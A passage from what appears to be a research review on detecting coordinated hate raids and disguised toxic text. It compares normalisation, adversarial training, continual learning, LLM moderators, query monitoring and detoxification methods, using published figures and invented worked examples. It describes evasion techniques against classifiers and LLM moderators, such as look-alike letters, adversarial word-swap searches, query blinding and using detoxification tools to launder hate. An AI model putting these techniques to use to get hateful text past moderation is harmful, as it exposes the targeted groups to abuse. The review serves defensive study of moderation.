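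One of the groups that Elmas and colleagues found had copied a sentence from a public campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The sentence urged US lawmakers to press for de-escalation. The researchers judged that this group and three others were consistent with open organising, while four groups looked more like covert operations, but they could not confirm either judgement without more data about the accounts. They warn that treating coordination itself as harmful would misclassify most of the groups and could suppress legitimate collective action.

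A platform that looks for coordination risks silencing people who defend the target of a hate campaign. If 300 people send the Varnian journalist the same message of support, near-duplicate matching and surge detection will both flag the messages as a possible raid. A toxicity classifier can help separate support from abuse, except when supporters quote the abuse.

Platforms also lack reliable examples for measuring such mistakes. Each of these studies can show that a method finds the kind of campaign its researchers looked for, but not what share of all campaigns it finds.

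### Language models and combined signals

*TeleTwin* (2026) is a simulation of discussions on the messaging service Telegram, designed to test detectors against campaigns that use language models. According to the paper, these models make it easy to avoid a surface signal, which is many accounts pushing the same content at once. The paper also cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate when language models ran the accounts. Programs that try to recognise machine-written text are of limited help, because they examine messages one at a time and are less reliable on short posts in several languages.

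In a simulation, researchers know which accounts are coordinated, so they can measure how many of them a detector misses. The results apply to real platforms only if the simulated attackers behave like real ones.

Coordination leaves traces even when the wording varies. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated in 2020 that campaigns would use language models to paraphrase their posts, and reasoned that the posts would still carry the same hashtags. They found 1,809 accounts that had used identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day. Attackers can vary hashtags too, but the posts in a raid still have to reach the same target, usually within a short time.

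*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome romance games, proposes combining such traces with toxicity scores. It found 191 clusters of posts that might have been coordinated. Its suggested warning signs include similar wording within six hours, a rapid rise in the share of toxic posts, and activity by accounts with a large reach. A cluster with two of these signs would go quickly to a moderator. Three or more could make the posts less visible until someone had reviewed them. The study presents these as possible signs of coordination, not proof, and acknowledges that campaigns that vary their wording or post slowly would need other methods.

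Tracking the rise in toxic posts is promising because it could work even with a poor detector. Suppose a Twitch channel receives 600 harmless messages an hour and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or about 0.13 messages every 16 seconds on average. A raid then brings 36 differently worded messages in 16 seconds. The detector flags only 20% of them, or about seven, but that is more than 50 times the usual rate. A program that counted flags over time could therefore recognise the raid even though the detector missed most of the messages.

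The detector could still miss all 36 messages if they all used the same disguise or relied on insinuation. A heated argument between regular viewers could also produce seven flags, so the program should check whether the messages come from many accounts new to the channel.

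## Making detectors harder to evade and what it costs

A platform that looks for coordinated raids by counting flags over time still needs a detector that is hard to evade, because the count rises only if the detector flags some of a raid's messages.

Developers have tried several ways to make detectors harder to evade, and most of these methods do well in the developers' own tests. But many of those tests use disguises the developers chose, while a real sender who learns about a defence can switch to another disguise. Few studies have run a stronger test, in which the attacker can try again once the defence is in place.

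### Repairing the text before scoring it

The simplest defence is normalisation, which converts odd characters back to ordinary ones before the detector scores a text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that normalises in a fixed order. It replaces look-alike letters using a table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The table is necessary because standard conversion tools do not convert letters such as the Greek alpha.

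Its developers originally normalised the training texts as well, but found that this hurt the detector by removing disguises it could have learned from. They now train on raw text and normalise only the texts they want to score. Detecting AI-written text is a different task, but a toxicity classifier could lose useful examples in the same way.

*Baszta* (2026) tested a similar repair on a Polish safety classifier. Replacing letters with numbers lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.415, and the repair raised it to 0.471. This is a favourable test, because the repair reversed changes the developers had made themselves.

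Spelling errors can't be reversed with a fixed table. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) proposes autocorrect for them. It also proposes splitting words at underscores, which would split words that contain one legitimately. Autocorrect might change "Varnians" to "variants" if it has never encountered the word, and the insult would lose its target. Azumah, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Adversarial Cyberbullying and Hate Speech*, put a correction step before an older type of neural network and reported 87.6% accuracy, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

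The hardest disguises to repair are those that are also real words. "Looser" is a misspelled insult in "what a looser" but correct in "looser trousers", so a program has to consider the rest of the sentence. Kurita and colleagues built a denoising model to do this. They altered 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and trained the model to predict each original word from the letters as they appeared and the surrounding words. The detector then used the model's internal representation of the text, in which a disguised word should resemble the original.

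They compared it with BERT on the attack that had cut BERT's recall by a third or more, and also averaged their scores. The table gives recall on toxic texts.

| Texts and training | BERT | Denoising model | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, unaltered | 0.914 | 0.894 | – |
| Wikipedia comments, attacked | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| The same, after adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.799 |
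| Tweets, unaltered | 0.721 | 0.742 | – |
| Tweets, attacked | 0.342 | 0.388 | 0.404 |
| The same, after adversarial training | 0.446 | 0.596 | 0.604 |

The denoising model alone was hardly better than BERT. It handled altered letters slightly better, but padding hurt it more. Averaging the two models' scores helped on the Wikipedia comments, partly because it flagged more text in general. The published results imply that precision on the attacked comments was about 50% for the average and 59% for BERT alone.

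Training the denoising model requires knowing what kinds of changes senders will make, but not which words they will disguise. The test used the same kinds of changes as the training.

### Training on disguised text

Adversarial training adds texts altered to evade detection, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data. In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, it recovered about half of the recall that BERT had lost on altered Wikipedia comments, and about a quarter on altered tweets. BERT's F1 on unaltered comments fell slightly, from 0.685 to 0.653. Recall barely changed, so most of the drop came from extra false positives.

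Bespalov and colleagues used a more demanding test. They trained their detectors on attacked texts, then ran the ToxicTrap search again on the resulting detectors to look for remaining weaknesses. The recall figures below are for unaltered text, averaged over each detector's classes.

| Detector and training | Attack success, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, trained on ToxicTrap | 72% → 11% | 0.710 → 0.723 |
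| Tweets, trained on five other attacks | 72% → 6% | 0.710 → 0.641 |
| Wikipedia, two labels, trained on ToxicTrap | 99% → 60% | 0.794 → 0.811 |
| Wikipedia, several labels, trained on ToxicTrap | 99% → 72% | 0.515 → 0.535 |

Retraining worked well for the tweet detectors. Successful attacks on the first retrained tweet detector also had to change 33% of the words, up from 19%, and a message altered that heavily is less likely to keep its meaning. The Wikipedia detectors remained easy to fool. For both tweets and Wikipedia, the researchers repeated only the simpler searches, and the more thorough beam search might have found more successful attacks.

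The second row comes closest to testing unseen attacks, since that detector had never trained on ToxicTrap. But the five attacks it trained on include TextFooler and TextBugger, which swap words and letters in much the same ways as ToxicTrap. Its resistance also came with lower recall on ordinary tweets.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found that training classifiers on texts altered to fool them lowered accuracy on unaltered text in one dataset but not in another. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and altered the texts with a method that uses the model's own parameters, which is more access than an ordinary user has. On ToxiGen's mostly slur-free statements, the training raised the share of altered texts classified correctly from almost none to 45% for one model and 59% for the other, and accuracy on unaltered text rose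 slightly. On Wikipedia comments, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from about 95% to 89% for BERT and from 94% to 84% for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 92%.

They also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They switched off the two attention heads that contributed most to the attack's success. An attention head is a part of the model that combines information from different words. On the Wikipedia comments, switching off these heads raised accuracy on altered texts from zero to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

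That small loss of accuracy is misleading if the repair is meant as a defence against evasion. The numbers of attacked texts imply that at least 88% of BERT's altered comments, and 76% of RoBERTa's, were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. Switching off the heads mostly corrected these false positives, because those were the heads that recognised toxicity. The repair lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test comments by 36.9 points when 90% of them were toxic, compared with 1.7 points when 10% were. These figures imply that its recall on undisguised abuse fell by about 41 points.

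The repair also improved accuracy much more for statements about some groups than others. On altered ToxiGen statements, accuracy rose by more than 40 points for those about Native Americans but only about 10 for those about Chinese people.

### Updating the detector as disguises change

Detectors trained on one kind of disguise may not catch new kinds. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT detectors on one kind of disguise at a time and tested each on eight others. The detectors did well on the kind they were trained on, but no better than guessing on many of the others. When one detector is trained on each new kind in turn, it tends to get worse at catching the earlier ones.

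ContiGuard is a system that learns new disguises in sequence. First, GPT-4o-mini writes notes on what a disguised text might originally have meant and which clues suggest toxicity. A BERT encoder turns the text and the notes into two lists of numbers, x and a, and the system combines them as

(x + w × a) ÷ (1 + w).

The system learns the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, from the differences between the two lists. At 0 the notes have no effect, and at 1 they count as much as the text itself.

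During training, the system reduces the influence of numbers in the combined list that push the "toxic" and "harmless" labels in the same direction, because they don't help to separate the two classes. To limit forgetting, it keeps a few examples of each earlier disguise and penalises changes in how the detector represents them.

For the test, a program applied nine disguises to Jigsaw comments. Seven altered words, for example with look-alike letters, asterisks or abbreviations. The other two added text, either distracting words or an introduction by a made-up expert. Kang and colleagues kept only disguised comments that had fooled existing detectors. They disguised harmless comments too, so that detectors could not infer the label from the disguise alone.

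| Detector | Average accuracy on nine disguises |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 62.5% |
| Perspective | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 69.5% |
| BERT, trained on one disguise after another | 78.3% |
| ContiGuard without the notes | 82.0% |
| BERT, trained on all the disguises together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

ContiGuard was trained on 2,584 labelled examples of each disguise, which makes its lead over the commercial services less impressive. BERT trained on all the disguises together is a fairer comparison, and it did almost as well. ContiGuard's main advantage is that a site doesn't have to keep every old example and retrain on all of them whenever a new disguise appears.

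A second test used NoisyHate, a collection of disguised text written by people. ContiGuard outperformed both GPT-4o-mini (80.1%) and the best detector from the collection's original study (67.2%). This is stronger evidence, although the disguises in NoisyHate are milder. ContiGuard did slightly better on NoisyHate after training on only 20–60% of the data, perhaps because it had adapted less closely to the extreme disguises.

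Training on 20% of the data, about 500 examples, took around nine minutes per disguise. Somebody would first have to notice the disguise and label the examples, so training can't stop a raid that lasts 16 seconds, but it could help against later raids that reuse the disguise. Both tests used disguises fixed in advance, and no attacker changed tactics in response to an update.

### Language models that interpret the message

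A large language model can often work out what a disguised word means without special training, which makes it an obvious alternative to this repair work, but GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that the ability has limits. Its accuracy on Kang and colleagues' comments was 85.8% for the plain versions and 16 points lower for the disguised ones.

Language models built for moderation have a similar weakness. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard 2, again using its parameters, and succeeded 80.5% of the time. A sender without access to the parameters could prepare texts on a small public model. Llama Guard 2 caught the original but missed the altered version for 31–42% of the toxic ToxiGen texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa.

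EvoHarmBench tested newer models against an attacker that adapts to their decisions, and the attacker usually evaded them. Jian and colleagues found that fine-tuning smaller models on a platform's ordinary moderation data made little difference.

### Watching for people who test disguises

A provider that logs recent requests could detect the hundreds of near-copies that a search such as TextFooler sends and block the account before the search finishes.

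*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach. A neural network turns each request into a list of numbers, and the system measures its distance from the most similar earlier requests. If they are too close, the system treats them as part of an attack. In the study, this easily detected the leading search attacks of the time. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a general strategy for evading its own defence. Few of the other defences described here have been tested this way.

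Researchers have developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, and later work found weaknesses in them. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the original system clears its records after each detection, so it catches only a small share of an attack's requests, and a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts. The paper also presents its own monitoring system, but known attacks can bypass it, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Another method flags accounts whose requests often score close to the threshold, since an attacker's search tends to end there.

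Monitoring also causes false alarms. Successive stills from a security camera look like an attack on an image classifier, and the greetings in a friendly Twitch raid would look like one to a moderation service. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the share of attacks that monitoring systems can detect at a given rate of false alarms, so better engineering can improve this trade-off only up to a point.

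For hateful text, the bigger limitation of monitoring requests may be that attackers don't have to test their texts on the real service. Nobody can monitor requests to a detector that the attacker has downloaded, and in HateBench, some of the texts prepared on an imitation of a detector still got past the original. EvoHarmBench's rewriting program also needed far fewer attempts than TextFooler, so it would leave far fewer requests for monitoring to catch.

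### Who pays for a lower threshold

A site can catch more disguised hate by lowering its classifier's threshold. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it receives 10,000 posts, of which 60 are plainly hateful, 40 are disguised hate and 9,900 are harmless. Varnian users wrote 400 of the harmless posts, in their own dialect or about abuse they have received.

| Threshold | Plain hate flagged (of 60) | Disguised hate flagged (of 40) | Varnians' harmless posts flagged (of 400) | Other harmless posts flagged (of 9,500) | Precision |
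|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 8 | 20 | 95 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 20 | 80 | 380 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 57 | 30 | 160 | 1,140 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 12 more disguised posts but flags 345 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches another 10 disguised posts and flags another 840 harmless ones. At 0.3, the site flags 40% of harmless posts by Varnians, the group the lower threshold is meant to protect, and 12% of everyone else's.

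Real detectors show the same kind of imbalance. In a review of earlier research, Chance and Chang report that hate speech classifiers associate features of African American English, identity words and reclaimed slurs with toxicity. A classifier can learn in training to associate a dialect's vocabulary with toxicity, just as it can a group's name, even if nobody intended it.

Dialect bias may also affect newer language models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, when the text was in African American Language, and they frequently scored the mainstream version of a text higher. Reward models are not toxicity classifiers, so this shows only that dialect bias persists in related systems.

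Adjusting a classifier's threshold can't always fix its errors, as reclaimed slurs show. Chance and Chang found that OpenAI's moderation model often gave elevated hate and harassment scores to posts that the community regarded as reclaimed, while many derogatory uses of one slur scored close to zero for hate. A site that lowered its threshold far enough to catch those derogatory uses would flag the reclaimed ones first. WildGuard, a moderation model built mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post in the test.

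Changing the written policy can work much like changing the threshold. When the researchers added to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the lower scores for derogatory posts also made the model more likely to miss them.

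A site can limit the damage by using the lower threshold only to choose posts for human review. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.3 would give reviewers 1,387 posts to read, 87 of them hateful. A filter that blocks posts by itself on a strict setting can block supportive ones too, as AutoMod's high rate of false positives on supportive sentences shows.

### Speed and cost in live chat

According to *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), live game chat typically requires a decision in under 100 milliseconds. The fastest language model in its test took 694 milliseconds, or 913 when it also looked up similar examples. The study recommends using faster methods for most messages and a language model only for uncertain cases.

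Smaller specialised models have narrowed the gap with larger general-purpose ones. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared systems that check the prompts people send to AI models and the models' responses. The best at checking prompts, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones, flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones and took less than 250 milliseconds. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and took 724 milliseconds. Chatbot prompts differ from disguised insults in a game, so the detection rates may not apply to those insults, but the speeds are a useful guide.

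On a busy platform, cost can matter more than delay. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured both for 1,000-byte messages (roughly 1,000 English characters) attached to transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The last column shows what it would cost, at those prices, to process the 244.7 million chat messages that Han and colleagues recorded on Twitch in two weeks.

| Model | Seconds per message | Cost per million messages | Cost for the Twitch messages |
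|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.90 | $35 | $8,500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | $690 | $169,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65 | $4,450 | $1.09 million |

Chat messages are usually much shorter than 1,000 bytes, so the actual cost would probably be lower, unless the site sent a long policy with each message. The prices are from 2025, but their range shows how much the cost depends on the model. *GMP* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5 moderated best but could be too slow and expensive for live use, and that mid-sized models could handle most routine traffic.

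Spending more doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested giving models example decisions as well as a written policy. Across the models tested, the examples improved the results little or not at all. With Gemini 3.5, they raised the cost of the test to between $113 and $494, depending on how the researchers chose the examples, which was far more than the cost with the policy alone.

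Once trained, ContiGuard can also run without GPT-4o-mini, and then processes about 220 texts a second. That would just keep up with the average of 200 messages a second in Han and colleagues' recordings, but not with busy periods.

If a fast classifier selects the messages that a slower model reviews, the slower model never sees disguised messages that the fast one misses. A platform could also send the slower model any messages that arrive in a sudden burst from accounts new to a channel. Checking the 36 messages of a typical Twitch raid with GPT-4.1 would cost less than three cents. Friendly raids would trigger the check too, but most of their greetings should pass it.

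## Whether detection gaps justify more research on detoxification and safety

Besides filtering training data and testing language models with detectors, AI developers use them for detoxification, which means reducing the toxic text a language model produces or rewriting toxic text into neutral text. This suggests an argument for more research:

1. Developers use detectors to filter training data, score models' answers and guide detoxification.
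2. Detectors miss some hateful text and flag some harmless text.
3. Those errors pass into the models and into claims about how safe the models are.
4. Detectors and detoxification therefore both need more work.

Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues classified by their use of Perspective, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Shen and colleagues point out that such uses assume detectors can recognise hate written by language models, which nobody had thoroughly tested before HateBench. The assumption was fairly accurate for undisguised text, where the best detectors had macro F1 scores above 0.8. Shen and colleagues call for better detectors and stronger platform enforcement, not for more work on detoxification.

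The best evidence that detectors' errors pass into language models comes from the experiments in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Both teams blame biased detectors or their training data, and call for better detectors.

TextFooler's 97% success rate in HateBench adds little to the case for more research on detoxification and safety. An attacker alters text on purpose, but an ordinary request doesn't make a language model disguise an insult. For filtering and testing models, errors on unaltered text matter more, such as Perspective's 75% miss rate on ToxiGen and the false positives on the word "gay". The exception is when a developer trains or steers a model to get low toxicity scores, which can lead it to produce toxic text that the detector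 misses, even if nobody intends this.

### How a detector guides detoxification

A developer can use a detector at several points. Before training, the developer can score every document and discard those above a threshold. Later, the developer can continue training the model on text that the detector rated harmless. Other methods work while the model is writing. PPLM (plug and play language models) attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal state and repeatedly adjusts that state to lower the toxicity score. The simplest method has the model write several answers and returns the one with the lowest score.

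All these methods treat the toxicity score as a measure of harm. Suppose a model writes three sentences, and a classifier scores them as follows (the scores are invented). "Varnians are idiots" gets 0.93, "Gay Varnians held a parade on Sunday" gets 0.45, and "Towns were safer before the Varnians came" gets 0.12. Returning the lowest-scoring sentence avoids the open insult but chooses the insinuation over the harmless sentence. A developer who trained the model on its lowest-scoring answers could teach it to insinuate more often.

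### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created a widely used test of detoxification, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, which Perspective scores. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored about 0.5 or higher, for OpenAI's GPT-2 and a model that Welbl and colleagues trained at DeepMind.

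| Model and method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, with a list of banned words | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-2, after more training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, with PPLM | 17% | 49% |
| DeepMind's model | 44% | 87% |
| DeepMind's model, with filtered training data | 17% | 41% |
| DeepMind's model, with filtered answers | 5% | 31% |
| DeepMind's model, with both filters | 1% | 8% |

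The 48% figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts every harmless prompt that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, only about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations would be toxic. PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues sampled 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which may make PPLM look less toxic than it was.

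Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the continuations. Average toxicity fell in both the human ratings and Perspective's scores, which confirmed that detoxification worked. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". As toxic text becomes rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a detector flags, as they do on a site with little hate. Lowering the score further might then remove mainly harmless text.

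The study is much weaker evidence that harm remains undetected. Welbl and colleagues deliberately selected many continuations with high toxicity scores for the human ratings, and they did not examine stereotypes or other subtle harms.

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained, and the model did about as well as a model less than a third its size. Its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White Aligned English.

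A detector can mislead developers about the result of filtering. After filtering, Perspective still flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of tweet prompts in African American English and 14% of those in the other dialect. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both dialects, although they rated only 100 samples of each.

Xu and colleagues measured how detoxification affected GPT-2's language quality using perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. The steering method PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in White Aligned English by 2.1, and that of harmless tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White Aligned English. With GeDi, another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high at a strong setting.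 People who compared the models' answers also found that quality dropped more for prompts in African American English.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' training data, in which people had disproportionately labelled African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic. The experiments used models far smaller than today's, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The same labelling bias could still affect any developer who filters with a biased detector.

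### Recent methods

Filtering removes whole documents, although often only a few words in them are toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) looks for the tokens that lead a model to write toxic text. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training data were given slightly more weight. It compares each token's influence on toxic and harmless continuations, and selects up to 2% of the training tokens. It keeps these tokens in the training data but penalises the model for predicting them.

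Coalson and colleagues used the detector Detoxify both to choose the toxic examples that guided the method and to grade the results. They then graded the same texts with a second detector, trained to recognise implied toxicity. For each prompt, Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, generated 25 continuations. The table shows how much each method reduced the highest score among them, averaged over the prompts.

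| Method | Reduction according to Detoxify | Reduction according to the implied-toxicity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents with banned words | 22% | 18% |
| Removing documents that Detoxify flags | 36% | 26% |
| DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers | 25% | 27% |
| RAD, which steers the model's choice of words | 72% | 48% |
| IF-Guide | 80% | 55% |

IF-Guide did best on both measures, so its success is not merely due to being graded by the detector that guided it. But its advantage shrank on the second measure, as did RAD's. Detoxification may have removed open abuse more thoroughly than implied hate, or the second detector may produce more false positives. Only human ratings could settle which explanation is right.

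Training Pythia-1B with the method from the start also worsened its perplexity, from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying the method to already trained models reduced toxicity about as much and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

Removing toxic text from training data may even be counterproductive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained with more 4chan text produced more toxic text but were better at recognising toxicity. When the researchers steered the models away from toxic language, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on clean text alone.

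Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples stores the concept of toxicity mixed up with unrelated concepts, so toxicity is hard to suppress without damaging them. More toxic examples help to separate it. They call their result a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong for one size of model and one source of toxic text. The result still gives developers a reason to test filtering and steering together, because a filter that improves a model before steering might make the finished model worse. An LLM moderator also has to recognise hate, which is harder if its developer removed most examples of it from the training data.

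Researchers still often judge detoxification by what automated detectors flag. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) counts an answer as toxic if Perspective scores it above 50%. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic training data and reports that the resulting model used far fewer toxic words and received lower classifier scores. Counting toxic words doesn't detect insinuations, however. *CausalDetox* (2026), which changes selected attention heads in a model, acknowledges that subtler harms may persist and that its method may not detect them.

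### Rewriting an insult without removing it

Programs that rewrite users' posts have similar trouble with implied hate. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), a competition entry that combines a word list with a classifier, reliably removed profanity but often left sarcasm and stereotypes in place. In a message demanding a description of someone's breasts, it replaced the slang word with "breasts" and kept the demand. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports better results than human-written rewrites on several benchmarks, but also reports that its method handles implied toxicity poorly, mainly because its training data had no examples of it.

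Large language models seem to do better. In *AraDetox* (2026), three native speakers judged rewrites of offensive Arabic posts by GPT and Gemini models. The models generally removed the offence and preserved the meaning in about 87–93% of cases.

Making a message polite while preserving its meaning works well for a customer who swears about a late parcel, but poorly for hate speech, where the meaning is often the problem. A program could turn a vulgar post about Varnian thieves into "I am concerned about how much Varnians steal" and score well for both politeness and preserved meaning. The result would resemble the soft hate speech that Su and colleagues found harder to detect than open hate.

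The same weakness could make a rewriting tool useful for evasion. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, describe a program that identifies the words that most influence a toxicity classifier, hides them and has a language model fill the gaps. It tries different replacements and looks for the text with the lowest cost:

cost = −p + 0.3 × d.

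Here p is the classifier's probability that the new text is harmless, and d measures how far its meaning is from the original, from 0 for identical meanings to 1 for opposite ones. Suppose the original is "Lazy Varnians ruin every town" and the program has two candidates, with invented figures:

| Candidate | p | d | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Varnians love every town | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
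| Typical Varnians change every town | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.894 |

The program chooses the second candidate, which still hints at blame, because it is closer to the original and the classifier scores it as barely toxic. TextFooler similarly searches for a small change that makes a detector relabel a text. Bhan and colleagues recognise the similarity and warn that a dishonest user could use a detoxification tool to make a toxic text seem harmless. Users could also study the rewrites to work out a platform's rules. The researchers recommend checking for texts altered to fool classifiers and retraining the classifiers often as vocabulary changes.

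They discuss this risk but do not test it. A different classifier from the one that guided the program labelled between 83% and 95% of its rewrites non-toxic, depending on the collection. Five people also ranked the program's rewrites by toxicity against those of three other methods. A ranking can show which rewrite is least toxic, but not how many are still hateful.

The risk is highest for tools that detoxify badly, because a tool that removes the hostility leaves the attacker with a harmless message. HateBench's paraphrase attack often failed for this reason. EvoHarmBench showed that a capable general-purpose language model can also rewrite hateful text while keeping its meaning, so withholding detoxification tools would do little to stop evasion.

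### When one detector filters, labels and grades

Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in research that relied on Perspective. Researchers used its scores to label training data, trained models or steering methods on those labels, and then graded the results with Perspective or with tests it had labelled. Developers also filtered training data with it. Perspective was therefore often the standard for judging quality even when its own quality was in question.

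Suppose Perspective gives a low toxicity score to "Towns were safer before the Varnians came" and a high one to a friendly sentence about gay Varnians. A training-data filter that uses these scores keeps the insinuation and removes the friendly sentence. A model trained on the remaining text sometimes makes similar insinuations and seldom mentions gay people. Perspective gives this model an excellent toxicity score, so testing it with Perspective again can't reveal either fault.

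The standard also changed as Jigsaw retrained Perspective. Researchers could not choose a fixed version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts. The 49% fall in toxic labels mentioned earlier comes from their rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts*, although their published counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) imply a 46% fall.

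They also rescored the answers of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old at the time. The toxicity scores of 13 models changed, which altered the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its answers were the same.

Such changes can make a new method look better than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, the average highest toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's current scores with UDDIA's published ones could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for progress. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison and recording the date, but nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective once it closes.

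Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new detectors with it. They also propose ten requirements for a successor, including fixed versions, a stated scope, separate results for each language, and independence from the systems it evaluates. An earlier finding they cite shows why separate results are needed. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

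They judge that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clearly defined scope. Researchers can keep a copy of Detoxify, for instance, but it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its endpoint, as Jigsaw did with its own.

Hartmann and colleagues did not build or test a successor to Perspective, and they acknowledge that they based their account of the loop on a literature review rather than measurements. They also note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. The rescoring experiments leave little doubt that the results were hard to reproduce, but it is less certain how much the loop harmed finished models.

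### The case for better detectors

Research on detectors has the broadest justification, because moderation, data filtering and model testing all depend on them. The main objection is that stronger filters can silence the people they are meant to protect, and the 2021 experiments suggest that the same can happen inside a language model. This is a good argument against lowering thresholds or filtering more training data with today's detectors, but a weaker one against research, since a better detector could miss less hateful text and also flag less harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off they observed.

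Better technology would not settle who decides what counts as toxic. *CausalDetox* warns that people could use detoxification to suppress legitimate content or censor marginalised voices. A more accurate detector would also help them do this. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want affected communities to help define toxicity and researchers to preserve disagreements instead of averaging them away.

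Researchers who study evasion also have to decide whether to publish attacks. Shen and colleagues argue that the benefits of exposing the weakness outweigh the risks. Before publication, they sent their draft and labelled texts to OpenAI, Jigsaw and the developers of the free detectors. They review each request for access to their code and data.

Attackers probably get little additional help, because TextFooler had been public for years. But defenders have also benefited only modestly. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but when Becker and colleagues reran the attacks, OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted them only slightly better. After the first published attack on Perspective, Jigsaw improved the scores for the published examples, though perhaps not for similar ones.

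Researchers can limit the risk by publishing success rates, types of attack and defences, while restricting access to ready-made hateful texts and working attack code. These restrictions make results harder for others to check. In their rerun, Becker and colleagues found a threshold mismatch in HateBench, which shows why some outsiders need access.

### The case for detoxification

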